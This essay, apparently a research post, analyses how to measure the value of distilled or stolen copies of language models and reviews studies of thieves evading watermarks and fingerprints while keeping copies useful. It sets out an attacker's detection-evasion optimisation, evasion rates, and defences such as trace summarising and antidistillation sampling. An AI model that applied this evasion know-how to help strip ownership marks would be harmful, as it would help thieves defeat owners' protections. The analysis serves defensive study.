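In an agentic task, the tester can score each step or only the finished task. If a copy gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes a task of k steps with probability pᵏ. A copy that is right on 90 percent of steps therefore completes a ten-step task about 35 percent of the time, and one that is right on 95 percent completes it about 60 percent of the time.

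If the 95 percent model is the victim and the 90 percent model is its copy, the copy's relative utility is 0.95 when the tester scores steps and 0.58 when the tester scores tasks. With 20 steps per task, the task-based figure would fall to 0.34. A customer who wants a booked flight or a working program gets nothing from nine correct steps and one failed step, so the task score is closer to what that customer would pay for. The step score is more useful to an attacker who is still training the copy, because it shows improvement long before the copy can finish many tasks.

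Real errors are rarely independent. With ten steps per task and 90 percent accuracy per step, the completion rate could be anywhere from 0 percent, if every task contains exactly one error, to 90 percent, if all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks. A copy may also correct its own mistakes. If the weaker copy corrected half its errors before they did any damage, its effective accuracy would be 95 percent per step and it would complete as many tasks as the victim, provided that the victim corrected none. The only reliable way to measure the task score is to run the copy on whole tasks.

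### Scores closer to economic value

A copy that is slightly worse than its victim and much cheaper to run may be worth more. One way to allow for this is to score the net value of each task:

net value = v·a − ℓ(1 − a) − c

Here a is the model's accuracy, v the value of a right answer, ℓ the loss from a wrong one and c the cost of running the model once. For a customer of the victim, c is the provider's price, and for the thief it is the cost of hardware and electricity.

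Suppose the victim model answers 90 percent of tasks correctly at 4 cents per task, the copy answers 80 percent correctly at 1 cent per task, and wrong answers do no harm.

| Value of a right answer | Victim's net value | Copy's net value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 5 cents | 7 cents | copy |
| 30 cents | 23 cents | 23 cents | tie |
| 1 dollar | 86 cents | 79 cents | victim |

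Accuracy alone gives the copy a relative utility of 0.89 in every row. If a wrong answer costs 50 cents, the victim leads the copy by 18 cents to 13 in the second row instead of tying with it, because the copy makes twice as many mistakes.

Using a quality threshold is another way to make the score better reflect a copy's value. Someone who publishes translations without editing them can use only the good ones, so the tester counts a translation as 1 if it reaches a set standard and 0 otherwise. If all of copy A's translations score 7 out of 10, while half of copy B's score 9 and half score 4, copy A has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But with a threshold of 8, copy A scores 0 and copy B scores 50 percent, while with a threshold of 6, copy A scores 100 percent and copy B still scores 50. Copy B's good translations are also worth less if the customer has to pay an editor to find them.

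These scores come closer to what a buyer would pay, but testers will find them harder to agree on. The value of a right answer depends on who is asking, even for a mathematics problem whose answer anyone can check. Running costs depend on the hardware and how busy it is. Dao and colleagues, for example, timed their models on a single H100 processor that handled 64 requests at once, and a different load would give a different cost per answer. Prices also change, so a copy's net value can rise or fall even if its answers stay the same.

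Net value can be negative, which also makes relative utility unreliable. If a right answer is worth only 4 cents in the example above, the victim loses 0.4 cents per task and the copy earns 2.2. Dividing the copy's net value by the victim's gives −5.5, which is meaningless. The difference, 2.6 cents per task in the copy's favour, still makes sense.

A tester who doesn't know the buyer can report accuracy and running cost separately, along with the value of a right answer at which the two models tie. In the example without losses from wrong answers, that value is 30 cents. Readers who know roughly what a right answer is worth can then tell which model is better, even if they disagree on the exact figure.

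## What the theft added

A copy that scores 80 percent when its victim scores 90 has a relative utility of 0.89, whether the attacker started with a model that scored 79 percent or one that could do nothing. To measure what the theft added, a tester has to compare the copy with the model the attacker started from and with the best model the attacker could have had without stealing.

### The share of the gap closed

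The comparison with the starting model asks how far the attack moved it towards the victim:

S = (U_copy − U_start) / (U_victim − U_start)

If the victim scores 90, the copy 80 and the starting model 50, S is 30/40, so the attack closed three quarters of the gap between the starting model and the victim. If the starting model already scored 79, S is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Published scores look quite different under this measure. The last two columns below were calculated from results by Liang et al., Li et al., and Gudibande et al.

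| Copy | Start | Copy | Victim | Relative utility | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, physical reasoning | 62.2 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Li, financial headlines (Llama) | 78.7 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Liang, news summaries | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Gudibande, 13B, narrow questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Gudibande, 13B, broad conversations | 20 | 15 | 31 | 0.48 | −0.45 |

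The copies in the top two rows have the same relative utility, but more of the headline copy's utility comes from its starting model. The news summariser reached more than half of its victim's score, although training on the victim's outputs added almost nothing. The copy trained on broad conversations scored lower than its starting model.

S becomes unreliable when the starting model is nearly as good as the victim. If the two models score 88 and 90, an error of one point in the copy's score changes S by 0.5. S also attributes to the victim every improvement from training, including those any teacher could have produced, such as learning how to lay out an answer. A tester can check for this by training the same starting model on the same prompts with answers from another source.

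The bigger weakness is that the attacker chooses the starting model. Suppose the target model scores 90. An attacker who raises a model's score from 50 to 80 closes 75 percent of the gap, and one who raises a model's score from 78 to 80 closes 17 percent, yet the two copies are equally good. If the model that scored 78 was free to download, the first attacker did a lot of work to end up with a copy only two points better than it.

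### The gain over the next-best alternative

The next-best alternative is the best model the attacker could have had without the theft, at comparable cost. The gain from the theft is

G = U_copy − U_alternative

With a free model that scores 78, G is 2 points. "Comparable cost" has to include the cost of both getting the model and running it. An attacker who can only afford to run an 8-billion-parameter copy should compare it with the best free model of about that size, after giving that model whatever training the same budget would have bought.

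A paying customer of the victim gets 90 without stealing anything, so theft only makes sense for someone who can't buy access, finds it too expensive, or wants a model to own, alter or resell.

A gain of 2 points is hard to establish. If the copy and the free model are tested on separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from −1.6 to 5.6, so the theft may have left the copy worse than the free model. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, each model would need about 6,500 tasks.

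Giving both models the same tasks can help a great deal. Let p be the share of tasks that only the copy gets right and q the share that only the free model gets right. Then G = p − q, and its standard error is

SE = √( (p + q − (p − q)²) / n )

Tasks that both models pass, or both fail, add nothing to the uncertainty except through n. On 1,000 shared tasks, a gain of 2 points could come about in any of these ways:

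| Only the copy right | Only the free model right | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| 110 | 90 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

Testing both models on the same tasks answers the question in the top row but not in the bottom one. It helps most when the two models are closely related, for example when the attacker built the copy from the free model.

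Choosing the free model with the highest test score as the alternative can also understate what the theft added. If ten equally good free models each took a separate 1,000-task test, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average, through luck alone. That is enough to cancel the gain in the example. Giving every model the same test reduces this error but doesn't remove it, so the tester should choose the alternative on one set of tasks and compare it with the copy on another.

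### When the victim only supplies labels

Before the large campaigns against language models, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* whether extracting an image or text classifier saves the attacker anything compared with training one without stealing. They split the cost of a model into collecting data, labelling it and training on it, and argued that theft aimed at accuracy succeeds only if it costs less than developing the model.

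The simplest attacker holds a random part of the victim's training data, without the labels, and sends the victim only that data. The amount of data explained most of the result.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy (%) | Copy with 10% of the data (%) | Copy with 50% of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.54 | 79.21 | 92.09 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 83.64 | 77.85 | 81.94 |

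Then they replaced the victim's answers with the true labels from the dataset, and the resulting models were almost equally accurate. It also made little difference whether the victim returned only a label or a probability for every category. The attacker's model didn't learn any faster from the victim than from the true labels. The probabilities helped somewhat when the attacker had little relevant data and filled the query budget with very different inputs.

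Shafran and colleagues call such a victim a "labeling oracle" because it tells the attacker what is in each picture, as a hired worker would. By their figures, Amazon's labelling service charged 4 cents an image, so an attacker with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images could have paid about 200 dollars to have all 5,000 labelled. Training on those purchased labels was the next-best alternative to theft, and the theft's gain in accuracy over it was close to zero.

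An attacker without relevant data can send other inputs, but needs far more of them. One well-known method generates its own images and uses 20 million queries. At that volume, the attack is cheaper than paying Amazon to label the whole collection only if each query costs less than about a hundredth of a cent. Adding images from other sources raised accuracy by up to 50 percent for an attacker with 1 percent of the training data, but by no more than 1.4 percent for an attacker with half of it.

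To find out why unrelated inputs work, the researchers also altered the victim so that it gave consistent but false answers whenever it wasn't confident about an input. In most settings, the copy's accuracy then fell close to, or below, that of a copy made without the unrelated queries. Some text queries were an exception because they resembled the real task too closely to be separated from it. Unrelated queries had helped because the victim's behaviour on them revealed its behaviour on inputs from the real task.

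Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the practical threat. I largely agree for classifiers like these, but the result partly follows from the choice of task, because CIFAR-10 shows everyday objects that anyone can name. They make an exception for medical data, which requires a doctor to label.

### Whether this holds for language models

A language model's answer may be a page of worked reasoning, which gives an attacker far more information to learn from than a label that picks one of ten categories. The experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on how much this matters. Liu and colleagues found that bare answers worked as well as complete responses. In the trace-rewriting study, bare answers worked much worse than full traces, though that gap is probably inflated.

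When the victim is a language model, hiring people to produce the training data can also cost far more than querying the model. If a qualified person charges 20 dollars for a worked solution and the victim charges 4 cents, 25,000 solutions cost 500,000 dollars from people and 1,000 dollars from the victim. The victim may still be only a labelling oracle, but at these prices hiring people is no longer a competitive alternative.

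An attacker could instead download a free model and have it write the 25,000 solutions without breaking anyone's terms of service. The fairest way to measure what a theft added would therefore be to train two copies of the same starting model, one on the victim's answers and one on a free model's answers to the same prompts, and compare the results.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes two common uses of a stronger model's outputs. Developers use them throughout the later stages of training, as example answers, as preferences between answers, or to check work. They also use them to transfer a specific skill, such as coding. The first use is close to what Shafran and colleagues had in mind, and a free model that is nearly as good could often replace the stronger one. The stronger model is harder to replace when developers want a skill that no free model has yet.

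The attacker's own resources still matter, as they did for classifiers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), what the copy can do depends partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and how much computing power is available to train the copy.

### OpenAI's experiment with traces and summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, compares what an attacker could gain from the reasoning summaries customers see with what they could gain from the exact traces OpenAI hides. The scores below come from a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

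The teacher, a model of GPT-6 Astra's class, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the exact traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components, and on SEC-bench Pro, which requires a model to reproduce real vulnerabilities in browser engines and the Linux kernel.

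| Test and stage | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on exact traces (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

These scores are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens under a weighted count. At about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the order on ExploitBench reversed, and the summary student scored 18.0 percent to the trace student's 13.6. An attacker limited to short reasoning would have done better with the summaries.

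The exact traces clearly added something at the largest budget. The student trained on them scored 7.8 points higher on SEC-bench Pro, which has 344 problems. If each student tried each problem once, the standard error of that difference would be at most about 3.6 points. The exact-trace student also scored higher on ExploitBench. But the summaries had some value too. After reinforcement learning, the summary student's score was 73 percent of the other student's on ExploitBench and 80 percent on SEC-bench Pro.

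Reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the choice of training text, raising the summary student from 1.5 to 30.6 percent on SEC-bench Pro. Some of that gain may depend on what the student had already learned from the teacher, and the attacker could have had some of it without any theft. Separating the two would require giving the starting model the same reinforcement learning with no data from the teacher. 日本時事新聞 gives no score for such a control, for the untrained starting model or for the teacher, so S and G cannot be calculated from its figures. The figures show only how much more an attacker gains from stealing the exact traces than from collecting the summaries.

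These tests also don't measure utility on benign tasks. OpenAI chose them to show a danger, and it argues that traces from permitted work teach skills that apply beyond that work.

OpenAI has one advantage in testing its own defence, since only it has the exact traces and can vary them while holding the student constant. But it also chose the student, the tasks, the amount of reinforcement learning and how much the summaries reveal, and it had a reason to want this result. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, notes that the company uses the finding to justify withholding the traces. O'Shei opposes this because customers pay for those tokens and need them to supervise the model. OpenAI's other numbers are more believable because it also published the reversal at small budgets, which doesn't help its case. The company says it will test other students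 and training procedures.

Another study got a different answer from OpenAI's. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that data easily obtained from current APIs improved a copy's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did when reinforcement learning followed. Both results could be right, because theirs concerns reasoning in general and OpenAI's concerns security work.

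### How good the free models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download instead of stealing a model, keep improving. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best of them were behind the best models on sale on 3 December 2026. Raschka took each open model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps comparable over time, then found the date when a model on public sale first reached that score.

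| Model | Index score | Days behind on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (leader, not open) | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open model) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open model) | 323 | 177 |

The lag grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but an attacker can only query models that a provider makes accessible, so the public lag is the right one to use here.

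The number of days free models take to match the victim shows how quickly the gain from a theft can disappear. If an attacker finishes a copy that matches the victim 60 days after the victim's release, and free models reach the same level after 93 days, the copy is ahead of them for 33 days. A copy that is weaker than the victim is ahead for less time, or never.

Other measurements show a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), so a thief who wants security skills has more to gain. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A tester who relies on public benchmarks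 may therefore overrate the free alternative and underestimate what the theft added.

The free models have a price advantage. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model scored three index points below the leading closed model and cost 60 percent as much.

### When the alternative may be partly stolen

If the accusations against Moonshot are true, some of the quality of Kimi, the best free model, came from earlier thefts. SCSP, an American think tank that favours stronger protection, accepts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores alone can't separate these from the gains due to distillation.

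This doesn't change the gain for a single attacker, who can download the free model however its makers trained it. In the running example, one more theft still adds 2 points. Measuring the combined gain from all the thefts requires a different baseline, the free models that would exist if nobody had distilled without permission. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the free model's score came from earlier extraction, but if it were 6 of the 78 points, the baseline would be 72 and the combined gain would be 8 points.

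Amazon Ergo gives a rough upper limit on how much extraction added to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo, a free model, scores 323 on Raschka's index, and Kimi scores 337. If Ergo did not benefit from unauthorised distillation, free models would have reached at least 323 without it, so extraction can account for at most 14 of Kimi's points. The limit fails if Ergo's developers built on open models that were themselves distilled, or learned from those models' published methods.

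## Why an attack must preserve utility, and what that rules out

If a stolen copy is 2 points better than the best free model, a thief who makes it 2 points worse could have used the free model instead. The usual reason to accept some loss is to hide the theft. An owner may add a statistical signal, called a watermark, to the victim model's outputs, and a copy trained on those outputs can pick it up. A stolen weight file may contain fingerprints. Hiding these marks usually means changing the copy, and most changes make it worse.

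Getting caught can cost the thief the whole model. In 2024, the makers of Llama3-V released a model derived from another team's work without proper credit. They withdrew it after outsiders exposed its origin by testing its answers, according to Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

### The argument

Security papers often assume that an attacker will keep the copy useful. The reasoning has three premises:

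1. The thief wants to use or sell the copy.
2. Other models can do the same work without a theft.
3. A copy no better than those models isn't worth the cost and risk of stealing.

It follows that the copy's utility has to stay above that of the best alternative, whatever else the thief does to it.

The second premise determines the minimum utility a copy must keep. A thief with no alternative might accept a copy that had lost half its ability. Each better free model raises that minimum, and by December 2026 the best free models were only about three months behind the leading commercial ones.

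The third premise depends on timing. Suppose a thief needs a gain of 1.5 points of utility to justify the queries, the training and the risk. A plan that ends with a copy 1 point better than the free model isn't worth starting. But once the copy exists, the money for queries and training is already spent, and only the running costs and the remaining risk still count, so the same 1-point lead may be worth keeping. A thief who underestimated how much concealment would lower the copy's utility could therefore end up using a copy they would never have set out to make.

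### The attacker's problem

Let m be a change to the copy f, and let τ be the lowest utility the thief will accept. The thief's problem is to

maximise Pr[ m(f) escapes detection ] over the possible changes m

subject to U(m(f); D, s) ≥ τ

Without the constraint in the second line, the problem would be trivial, because a copy that gives a blank answer to every question would escape every watermark and fingerprint test. The constraint rules out that copy and any other attempt to evade detection that lowers utility by more than U(f) − τ.

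If the copy scores 80 and the best free model scores 78, then τ is 78, ignoring the thief's costs. The thief can accept a change that lowers the copy's score by 1 point, but not one that lowers it by 5. Someone who stole the victim's weights would start from a score of 90 and could accept a much larger drop.

| Stolen model | Utility | After losing 1 point | After losing 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
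| Extracted copy | 80 | 79, allowed | 75, ruled out |
| Stolen weights | 90 | 89, allowed | 85, allowed |

The better a thief's copy is, the more utility it can lose and still be useful. A mark can protect the owner without being impossible to remove, as long as removing it lowers the copy's utility by more than the thief can tolerate, which is 2 points for the extracted copy and 12 for the stolen weights.

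The thief also has to measure the loss, which is as hard as measuring the gain from the theft. If, on 1,000 tasks, the altered copy fails 20 it used to pass and passes 10 it used to fail, the estimated loss is 1 point. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.1, so the copy may no longer be better than the free model.

A fixed threshold is a simplification because it gives no value to utility above τ. Suppose the thief can choose among three changes, and uses the free model if caught.

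| Change | Chance of escaping | Lead over the free model (points) | Expected lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 70% | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Heavy | 95% | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The heavy change solves the constrained problem, since it has the best chance of escaping and stays above 78. A thief who cares about the copy's quality would pick the moderate change. Adding a penalty for getting caught doesn't make the heavy change the best choice in this example, because any penalty large enough to make it better than the moderate change also makes the free model better than both.

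### Attackers who don't fit the premises

*SoK*, a review of watermarks for language models (not the review of explanation attacks with the same short title), describes the thief's goal as getting past ownership checks while keeping utility comparable to the original's. It lists uses of stolen models, including reselling them, avoiding fees, looking for weaknesses and spreading disinformation. The stated goal fits reselling and avoiding fees much better than the other uses.

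Neither line of the optimisation problem applies to an attacker who wants the copy for reconnaissance. The first premise fails because they need fidelity rather than utility. They also have little reason to disguise the copy, because the owner needs to see its outputs to check for a watermark or a fingerprint, and an attacker who uses the copy as a private practice target doesn't share them.

An attacker may want the copy for one harmful skill and not for benign tasks. Suppose the copy scores 60 at breaking into software and the best free model scores 45. A change that takes 30 points off the copy's benign utility and 1 point off this skill would violate the constraint as written, but the attacker would accept it because the copy would still score 59. The same inequality holds if the attacker's own tasks replace D. Some benign utility must still survive, though, because a copy that could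 no longer follow instructions or write working code would also be bad at breaking into software.

Someone who only wants to hurt the owner may even want to be detected. *SoK* describes spoofing attacks, which produce text that a detector wrongly attributes to the owner's model. If the text is offensive, the owner gets the blame. The text has to pass as the model's, but it doesn't have to be useful. These attacks work only on some watermarks and usually take many queries.

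An attacker can also hurt a model's owner by giving the stolen model away. Utility matters in this case because a leaked model takes customers only if people want to use it. Nasery and colleagues mention miqu-1-70b, a company's internal model that had been shared privately under early access and that an anonymous user published in 2024. The leaker's motive is unknown, but a person who gives a model away isn't weighing its sale value against the cost of stealing it.

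The argument also covers attackers who accept a small loss of utility, because the constraint permits one. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) assumes that thieves "may sacrifice slight utility in favor of fingerprint removal". "Slight" needs a number, which depends on the attacker. In the example, a 4-point loss is too much for the extracted copy but a third of what the weight thief can lose.

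I think the argument is sound for commercial thieves, the subject of most of the 2026 accusations. It fails for attackers who never intended to offer anyone a good model.

### How the tasks and the score move the limit

Suppose the copy scores 2 points higher than the free model on both short factual questions and other tasks, and a disguise lowers the copy's score by 6 points on the factual questions only. If factual questions have weight w in D, the average loss is 6w, so the disguise is allowed only when w is at most one third. A thief could therefore use it when selling a coding assistant but not a quiz app.

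The scoring function can matter even more, as *δ-Steal* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers trained copies on watermarked text and measured how often the watermark detector missed the copies' outputs. They judged utility by perplexity on web text, where lower is better, and by accuracy on MMLU. The models were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. These are the results for KGW, a common watermark, at the weakest and strongest of four main settings.

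| Model | Outputs that escaped detection (%) | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, watermarked, no attack | – | 4.46 | 44.5 |
| Llama 2 copy, weakest setting | 69.28 | 4.29 | 44.1 |
| Llama 2 copy, strongest setting | 83.14 | 4.71 | no figure |
| Mistral, watermarked, no attack | – | 4.43 | 58.6 |
| Mistral copy, weakest setting | 89.28 | 3.61 | 42.3 |
| Mistral copy, strongest setting | 96.95 | 4.73 | no figure |

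At the weakest setting, the Mistral copy had better perplexity than the watermarked model, but its accuracy was 16.3 points lower. An attacker who judged the copy by perplexity alone would think that disguising it had not reduced its utility.

Suppose the thief will accept a score up to 10 percent worse than the watermarked model's. Every Mistral setting in the table meets that limit on perplexity, including the one that escapes detection 97 percent of the time. None meets it on MMLU, where the copy needs at least 52.7 percent. Dang and colleagues also tried a setting ten times weaker than the weakest in the table. With it, the Mistral copy escaped detection 86 percent of the time, and they describe its accuracy as comparable to the watermarked model's. Judging by accuracy instead of perplexity therefore lowers this thief's evasion rate by about 11 percentage points.

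According to the paper's abstract, the attack reaches its 96.95 percent "without significantly compromising the adversary's model utility". That is fair for perplexity and for Llama 2, which lost at most 2.6 points on MMLU in the settings tested, but not for Mistral. With a second watermark, EXP, at a setting one step up from the weakest, Mistral's MMLU accuracy fell from 58.7 to 29.2 percent, a loss of seven eighths of its lead over guessing. The paper gives no MMLU score at the strongest setting, which produced the 96.95 percent figure.

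Part of Mistral's loss may be due to the format of its answers. In the same test, an older method of evading watermarks scored 9.6 percent, far below what guessing would score, so many of its answers were probably in a form the grader couldn't read. If some of the Mistral copy's answers were also unreadable, forcing the copy to choose an option would recover part of the loss.

Perplexity can also miss changes in meaning. In one sample, the watermarked text says that Donald Trump denies an allegation, while the copy's text says at the same point that his lawyer, Michael Cohen, revealed that Trump repaid him. The passages have perplexities of 4.12 and 5.05, and both read smoothly. Dang and colleagues say that the second shifts the focus while "retaining the core idea". But the claims are different, and a newspaper that used the copy to rewrite its reports would introduce an error.

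Training on more of the victim's outputs can make a copy more useful, but also easier to detect. A Llama 2 copy trained on 100 of the victim's outputs escaped detection 97.95 percent of the time, and one trained on 100,000 escaped 45.30 percent of the time. The first copy had little watermarked text to learn from, and probably learned little else from the victim either. An attacker who needs a lot of data to outperform the free model may therefore have a harder time hiding where the copy came from. The results include perplexity for each amount of data but not accuracy, so they don't show how steep this trade-off is.

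### What thieves of fingerprinted weights lose

Nasery and colleagues studied a thief who holds the weights of a fingerprinted model and sells access to it, while the owner can test it only by sending queries. They measured utility as average accuracy relative to the base model on four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (science), IFEval (instruction following) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, at about 1 and 8 billion parameters.

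The table gives results for six of the ten fingerprinting schemes attacked. For the first four, the owner accepts the fingerprint anywhere in the answer or a close match, which makes the fingerprint harder to hide.

| Scheme | Fingerprint queries that failed (%) | Loss of relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprints | 100 | under 5% |
| Chain-and-Hash | 95 | under 6% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100 | under 10% |
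| FPEdit | about 90 | about 10% |
| RoFL | 100 | none |
| Domain-specific watermarks | 65 | 8% |

Whether these losses are small enough to accept depends on the copy's starting score. The thief in this study has the weights, so in the running example the copy starts at 90. A 5 percent relative loss takes it to 85.5 and a 10 percent loss to 81. Both are above the free model's 78, so the constraint would rule out none of these changes. An extracted copy that starts at 80 falls to 76 after a 5 percent loss, and the thief would do better to download the free model.

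The thief wants to maximise the chance of escaping detection, which is also different from the percentage of queries that fail. Chain-and-Hash had 128 fingerprints in the model, so if 95 percent of them fail, about six still work. An unrelated model should match almost none, so six matches could be enough to identify the stolen one. If each query had an independent 95 percent chance of failing, all 128 would fail about once in 700 tries. The study's summary gives 100 percent for both Chain-and-Hash and FPEdit, which is higher than its own results for owners who search the whole answer.

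The same caution applies to the watermark study. If 96.95 percent of 2,000 test outputs escape detection, the detector still flags 61. Whether those flags are evidence of copying depends on how often the detector flags text from models that weren't trained on the victim's outputs.

### If the thief has another good model

Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief can't run a different model of the same quality. They need this assumption because otherwise the thief could answer customers with that model, and the owner's fingerprints would never appear. They consider such a thief uninteresting, since someone who already has an equally good model has no reason to steal one.

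If the other model is equally good at everything and costs the same to run, I agree with them. Evasion is then easy but pointless, because the thief gains nothing from the stolen model, and any disguise that reduces its utility makes it worse than the other model.

But two models can be equally good on average, or nearly so, and have different strengths. Suppose half the tasks in D are coding.

| Model | Coding | Other tasks | Utility |
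|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| Free model | 72 | 84 | 78 |
| Whichever is better for each task | 84 | 84 | 84 |

A thief who runs both gets 84, which is better than either model alone. If a disguise lowers the copy's coding score by 5 points, the combination still scores 81.5. The thief can therefore accept a change that was ruled out when relying on the copy alone, and the copy could lose up to 12 points at coding before the free model matched it. The free model, which has no fingerprints, might also answer some of the owner's tests. Free models therefore raise the utility that the stolen model has to beat, but they also make up for its weaknesses.

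The assumption was false for the models in the experiments, since anyone can download Llama and Qwen without fingerprints. These models stand in for a private model that nobody else can match. A larger model might lose less utility from the same disguise, because Nasery and colleagues found that their larger models kept more of their utility than their smaller ones. But they tested only two sizes, both far smaller than the leading models, so their results are a weak basis for predicting how much utility a leading model would lose.

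### Would users notice the damage?

An average over four benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. If a model scores 80, 80, 30 and 60, a 5 percent relative loss in the average could come entirely from the last benchmark, whose score would drop from 60 to 47.5. In the study, TriviaQA was the benchmark most sensitive to the strength of the attack, because it requires short factual answers. Customers who ask quick factual questions would notice the damage sooner than we would expect from the average.

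One sample shows the kind of mistake a customer might see. The prompt asked for a summary of about ten words that mentioned fossil fuel control and global bleaching, and the altered model wrote "Global warming, oil control and bleeding." The prompt was a fingerprint query, so ordinary users should see fewer errors like this.

The four benchmarks also leave out much of what people pay for, including programming, long conversations and tool use. Nasery and colleagues say they didn't study tool use or models that reason at length before answering. Small losses could matter more in these settings because errors compound over a long task. If errors are independent, a drop in the success rate from 99 to 98 percent per step cuts the share of 50-step tasks completed from 61 to 36 percent.

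Other losses, such as marks lost for an answer's format, might not bother anyone. A relative utility of 95 percent on these benchmarks shows that the model still works, but not that customers would keep paying for it. A thief who wants to know what customers will tolerate has to test the altered model on those customers' requests. An owner who wants to know whether a thief could disguise the model and still keep customers should do the same.

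### Do attackers measure utility?

The argument holds only if thieves can tell roughly how good their copies are. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI says that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". CyberInsider, a security news site, describes these as quality-control pipelines meant to detect when a provider has degraded or altered its responses.

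These checks apply to the victim's answers, before any training. If the agencies are right, the checks are good evidence that distillers care about the quality of their data, but only indirect evidence that they score the finished copy. An attacker who wanted the copy for reconnaissance would also reject altered answers, because training on them would make the copy less like the victim. But the skills the advisory says the companies sought, such as customer-service dialogue and creative writing, fit a commercial motive better than reconnaissance.

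Some attackers may track how closely the copy resembles the victim rather than its utility. The Frontier Model Forum describes a method in which a second program learns to tell the copy's responses from the victim's, and the attacker trains the copy until the program can't. A disguise that changed only the copy's style could fail this test without reducing the copy's utility.

The accused companies put their models on the market, which is the best evidence that utility matters to them. Customers and testing firms can compare Kimi with free and paid alternatives within days of a release, so even a company that never tested its own model would soon learn if a disguise had damaged it.

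## Defences that lower the copy's utility, and attackers who adapt

A thief gains from a stolen copy only if it beats the best free model, so a provider can make a theft pointless without catching the thief. In an output-perturbation defence, the provider changes the victim model's answers so that they still serve customers but train a worse copy. The most familiar kind is summarising the reasoning trace, but providers use others. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaked source code showed Anthropic's API silently adding made-up tool definitions to the model's instructions in some sessions of its coding tool.

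### The defender's two conditions

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* states the aim as two inequalities. With utility measured as accuracy, they are

U(copy trained on normal answers) − U(copy trained on altered answers) > δ

U(victim) − U(victim with altered answers) ≤ ε

The defender wants a large δ and a small ε. ε can even be negative if the alteration happens to correct some of the victim's mistakes. The defender can easily meet either condition alone, the first by answering every question with gibberish and the second by changing nothing.

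The first condition can exaggerate the attacker's loss. Suppose a copy trained on normal answers scores 80, the best free model scores 78, and a defence cuts the copy to 30. The attacker will throw the copy away and use the free model, so the defence has cost the attacker 2 points, not 50. The effective loss is

U(normal copy) − max[ U(altered copy), U(alternative) ]

and it can never exceed what the theft would have added. In this example, cutting the copy to 77 does the attacker as much harm as cutting it to 30.

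Free models also limit how large ε can be. If the victim scores 90 and the free model scores 78, a defence that lowers the victim's score by more than 12 points makes the paid model worse than the free one, which gives honest customers a reason to leave.

### Antidistillation sampling

Researchers have tested antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, more than any other defence. It shifts the victim's probabilities towards tokens that would harm a model trained on them. The provider doesn't know what model the attacker will train, so it uses its own small model, the proxy, as a stand-in. *ADS-C* (2026), a version for classifiers, describes the method as checking, for each possible output, whether a student model would get worse if it assigned that output a slightly higher probability.

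For language models the method has four steps.

1. The provider chooses a task, such as solving mathematics problems, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does it. It calculates the gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights θ makes it worse fastest. It does this only once.
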